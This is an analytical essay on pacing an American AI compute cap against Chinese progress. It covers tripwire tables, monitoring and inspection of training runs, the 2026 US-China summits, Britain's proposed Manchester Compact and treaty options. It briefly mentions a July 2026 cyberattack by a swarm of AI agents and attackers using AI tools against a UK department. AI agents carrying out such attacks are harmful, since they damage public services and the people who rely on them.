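|---|---|
| The American lead, averaged over three tests chosen in advance, is under three months in two monthly readings in a row | The cap ends within two weeks |
| China opens a single training site with more computing power than 300,000 H100 chips | The cap rises to three-quarters of January's level |
| Smugglers move more than 100,000 H100-equivalents into China in three months | The cap rises to three-quarters, and enforcement gets more staff |
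| A Chinese group steals the weights of an unreleased American frontier model | The cap ends once the company has closed the breach |
| China adopts a matching cap and lets inspectors check it | The United States extends its own cap by six months |

These numbers are illustrations, but they have to be consistent with each other. If the first trigger were four months instead of three, the slowdown alone could set it off, because the cap might reduce the lead to 3.25 months. Theft needs a separate trigger because a stolen model might not show up in any public test for months.

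Only the last row rewards China for slowing down. The others are warnings to Chinese leaders that they would gain little by speeding up, because the Americans would speed up too. In RAND's repeated game, a threat like that can make restraint last, provided the other side believes it.

### How it could fail

**The Americans might notice too late.** Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model that cuts the true American lead to three months. The company keeps the model to itself for two months, testers need another month, the second reading comes a month after that, and American developers take two weeks to return to full speed. That is a delay of four and a half months. The lead is down to about three weeks if China was gaining half a month every month, and China is six weeks ahead if it was gaining a full month.

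The trigger therefore has to be at least China's catch-up rate multiplied by the response delay, plus some reserve. If China gains half a month per month, a 4.5-month delay uses up 2.25 months of the lead, so a three-month trigger leaves a small reserve. At the faster rate of one month per month, the trigger would have to be above 4.5 months, which leaves less than two months of a 6.5-month lead for slowing down.

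Acting on one reading instead of two would save a month but cause more false alarms. Suppose the true lead stays at four months and about two-thirds of readings are within a month of the truth. Over six months, the chance of at least one reading below three months is about 65 percent. The chance of two in a row is only about 11 percent, if the errors are independent. In practice, the same flawed test might mislead people two months running, so the second reading would help less than these figures suggest.

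**The evidence might be disputed.** Epoch AI's upper estimate of the computing power that smugglers have moved into China is more than five times its lower one. With a range that wide, one agency could report that smugglers had crossed the 100,000 line while another reported that they hadn't come close. It is also hard to establish who carried out a cyberattack. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had to take services offline in November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but the authorities hadn't yet identified them, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

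The commitment should therefore name a panel to judge the evidence, give it a deadline, and specify what happens if its members can't agree. If disagreement automatically ended or extended the slowdown, the side that wanted that outcome would need only one stubborn panellist to get it. Raising the cap halfway to full speed would give both sides less reason to block a decision.

**People might move the trigger.** A company losing customers might look for reasons to raise it from three months to five. If the lead falls to 2.8 months, supporters of the slowdown might look for a flaw in one of the tests. Congress could make this harder by requiring a public vote on any change and a 60-day wait before it takes effect, with an exception for emergencies such as theft.

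China could also exploit a published trigger. A Chinese company that knew the slowdown would end on 31 July might finish a strong model in April and keep it secret until August. The United States could publish the triggers and keep secret some of the ways it checks whether they have been met, but Beijing has to know what the triggers are if they are meant to influence it.

### What outsiders can see

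Released models are the easiest to monitor, and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so tests of them are seldom far out of date. That could change, because Beijing's new export controls on AI might keep some of the best models in China, and an American slowdown would give a Chinese company about to overtake its American rivals a reason to hide its progress.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 300,000 H100s would need roughly 430 megawatts, about as much electricity as several hundred thousand homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines during construction, which could give months of warning before the first training run. But a photograph can't show which chips are inside, or whether they are training a frontier model or recommending videos. A company could also spread a training run over several smaller sites, with some loss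 of efficiency.

Chip purchases leave records at manufacturers, customs offices and cloud companies. These records miss smuggled chips, and outsiders can learn less from them about chips that China makes itself. Estimates of how many chips China has are therefore very uncertain, but a sudden change, such as several companies sending all their new chips to one place, might be easier to spot.

Algorithms are much harder to observe. A better training method can fit in a few pages of notes, and it needs no new building. Outsiders also can't see how good an unreleased model is, or how much of a company's research is done by AI. Tripwires based on compute would therefore give decent warning of a huge state project but poor warning of another surprise like DeepSeek's R1. Spies and defectors might reveal some of what outsiders miss, but perhaps only years later, as happened with Soviet biological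 weapons.

### Checking limits with China's help

If China agreed to a limit of its own, inspectors could look inside the buildings. They could start by registering chips and checking where they are. A server at a known location can send a signal to a chip, and the delay before the reply shows how far away the chip can be. A reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. But many chips already in use don't have this feature, and smugglers have no reason to register theirs.

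Inspectors would need to know what chips are doing as well as where they are. Developers could keep records of each training run, including its data, its code and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments of the run on chips they trust and check whether the results matched. If a company had falsified 5 percent of the segments in its records, checking 60 segments would catch it about 95 percent of the time.

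The developer might reasonably fear that the inspectors would steal its methods. The two governments could confine the checks to a sealed facility they had built together, but neither would easily trust the equipment. Reinforcement learning can also look much like a model serving customers, so a company might pass off forbidden training as ordinary business. And random checks cannot catch a run at an undeclared site.

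Verification can be useful without catching every violation. Suppose China accepts a cap on compute and secretly exceeds it by 20 percent. At IFP's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling, China would gain a little under a month. If it promised to halve its compute and secretly changed nothing, it would gain the full 3.25 months. Inspectors therefore need to reliably find large hidden sites, while the United States could cover smaller violations with its reserve. This is less reassuring once AI does most AI research, because even a small hidden project might then benefit greatly from a better algorithm.

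### Three summits in 2026

In 2026, the two governments worked on simpler matters. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's Foreign Ministry confirmed plans for an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

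The United States and China had already tried this in May 2024, when their diplomats and security officials met in Geneva. Both sides explained their views on AI risks, and China complained about American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

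Trade negotiators lead the new dialogue. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up within their economic talks and held a first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. They are more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, and they see each other often. But a dispute over tariffs could now delay talks about AI accidents.

At those September talks, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of national security incidents involving AI. Export controls were not on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Days later, as Xi's visit to Washington ended, both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*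 (2026) prints the two texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to reveal. For example, the July attack by a swarm of AI agents did little damage, so a government could decide that it was too minor to report, even though it was the kind of early warning that another country's developers would want.

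Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons. In a speech on 10 November, he said both sides also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The headline of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) overstates what Trump told NBC. He said both leaders had a strong interest in the subject and added, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," but said they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety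 risks and keep AI under human control. Trump was therefore describing a shared attitude, and he named no rule that either country had accepted.

The next day Bessent announced something more specific. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent also did not say what counts as involvement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the possibility that a commander might approve a whole operation and leave every strike in it to software.

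| Meeting | What both governments reported | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Further talks about AI | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, another exchange in November, and an incident channel | US: agreement to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | A shared interest in AI safety, in general terms | US: people involved in major military operations; support for "minimum guardrails". China: closer coordination to keep AI under human control |

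### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring more countries into the discussion. In 2027 it will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the proposal's four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

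Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though it described itself as "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

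The compact would not limit how capable AI can become, and leaders are not due to agree it until a summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. A year is nearly twice the American lead by IFP's estimate, and Burnham himself said the world couldn't wait that long to act. The standards could be useful much sooner, because any later agreement on limits would need tests that American and Chinese developers accepted. Britain has also offered its institute's evaluators to other countries.

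Persuading Washington will be difficult. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and in Shenzhen he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". China has been keener on international bodies, at least those it helps to design. Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials would like to put in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Support for such a body is weak evidence of restraint, because China could join it without slowing down any Chinese company.

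### What talks can test

Sceptics can point out that three summits produced no limit on AI capability, training or chips. Neither government has explained how anyone would check even the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their enemies, which gives them a reason to cut people out of those decisions. Even if Beijing signed a stricter treaty, it could cheat, as Moscow did on biological weapons.

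Trump's position is another obstacle, because verification would require the United States to open up its AI work at least a little. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News reported that after the summit he told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up," and said he had no wish to share American work with a country that was behind.

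Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rule on overseas data centres, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States talks about shared dangers while doing all it can to keep China behind. They may also wonder how long an American promise would last. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and one analyst told CNA that this left Trump less room to deliver what he had promised.

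All this is a good reason to expect little from the current talks. It is a weaker reason to think that China would refuse every limit, because neither government has publicly offered the other a limit that would bind both equally. China's response to such an offer, even a refusal, would be better evidence than its refusals of plans from American executives.

How much the United States can learn from China accepting a proposal depends on what China would give up by accepting. Suppose an American official is 80 percent sure that China would continue at full speed whatever the United States did, and proposes that both countries report serious incidents. If China were determined to continue, it might have a 50 percent chance of accepting, since it would give up little by reporting. If it were willing to slow down, the chance might be 90 percent. If Beijing accepts, the official should still be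 69 percent sure that China would continue.

Now suppose the offer is a 60-day wait after each major new model, with inspectors in both countries. A determined China might accept this only 10 percent of the time and a willing one 60 percent. Acceptance would lower the official's estimate that China will continue from 80 percent to 40, and refusal would raise it to 90. In the earlier example where pacing alone carried a 40 percent chance of a Chinese lead, pacing was the better choice only if China was less than 53 percent likely to continue. The official would therefore switch to pacing if China accepted.

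The official would also need to check that a China willing to slow down could accept the offer. If the United States demanded inspections in Shanghai but refused them in California, China's refusal would be very weak evidence about its attitude to slowing down.

### What a treaty would ask of each side

The hardest question for any treaty on compute is whether its limits should preserve the American lead. If both countries halve their compute, the American advantage stays at 16 to 1, by IFP's estimate, and China accepts second place for as long as the treaty lasts. If both accept the same ceiling, set at China's current level, American companies give up fifteen-sixteenths of their compute. Beijing has already objected to Amodei's version of the first arrangement, and Congress seems unlikely to approve the second.

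A compromise could bring the ratio down gradually, perhaps to 4 to 1. If each doubling is worth 3.25 months, the United States would still have a 6.5-month lead from compute alone, although distillation would reduce it. China would let in inspectors in exchange for the smaller gap. The United States would get much more time to work on safety than it could safely take alone, in exchange for part of its lead.

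The two governments would also have to decide when the limits begin. If Lifland is right that safety will take many years, they should start soon. Both countries would then have to give up a lot while the worst dangers are still forecasts. American companies would have to leave expensive chips idle or put them to other uses, and Chinese companies would have to stop trying to catch up just as their models were getting close.

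The alternative is to agree now on a warning sign, such as AI that can do nearly all AI research, and to promise that when any developer reaches it, both countries will stop for a fixed time and hold a convention to negotiate further rules. This requires almost nothing of governments today, so more of them might sign. But the leader would have to stop when its lead was worth most, and admit that it had reached the threshold, which outsiders might be unable to see. The follower would have to stop too, before it had built the system everyone was worried about. If the follower kept going during the convention, it could catch up.

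Either kind of treaty would work better if the countries had practised with smaller steps. They could first use the incident channel for a real incident, then compare how they test the same open-weight model, and then try a matched 14-day wait like the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. The wait would use up only a small part of the American lead, and if either side broke it, both governments would learn where their monitoring was weak while there was still time to fix it.
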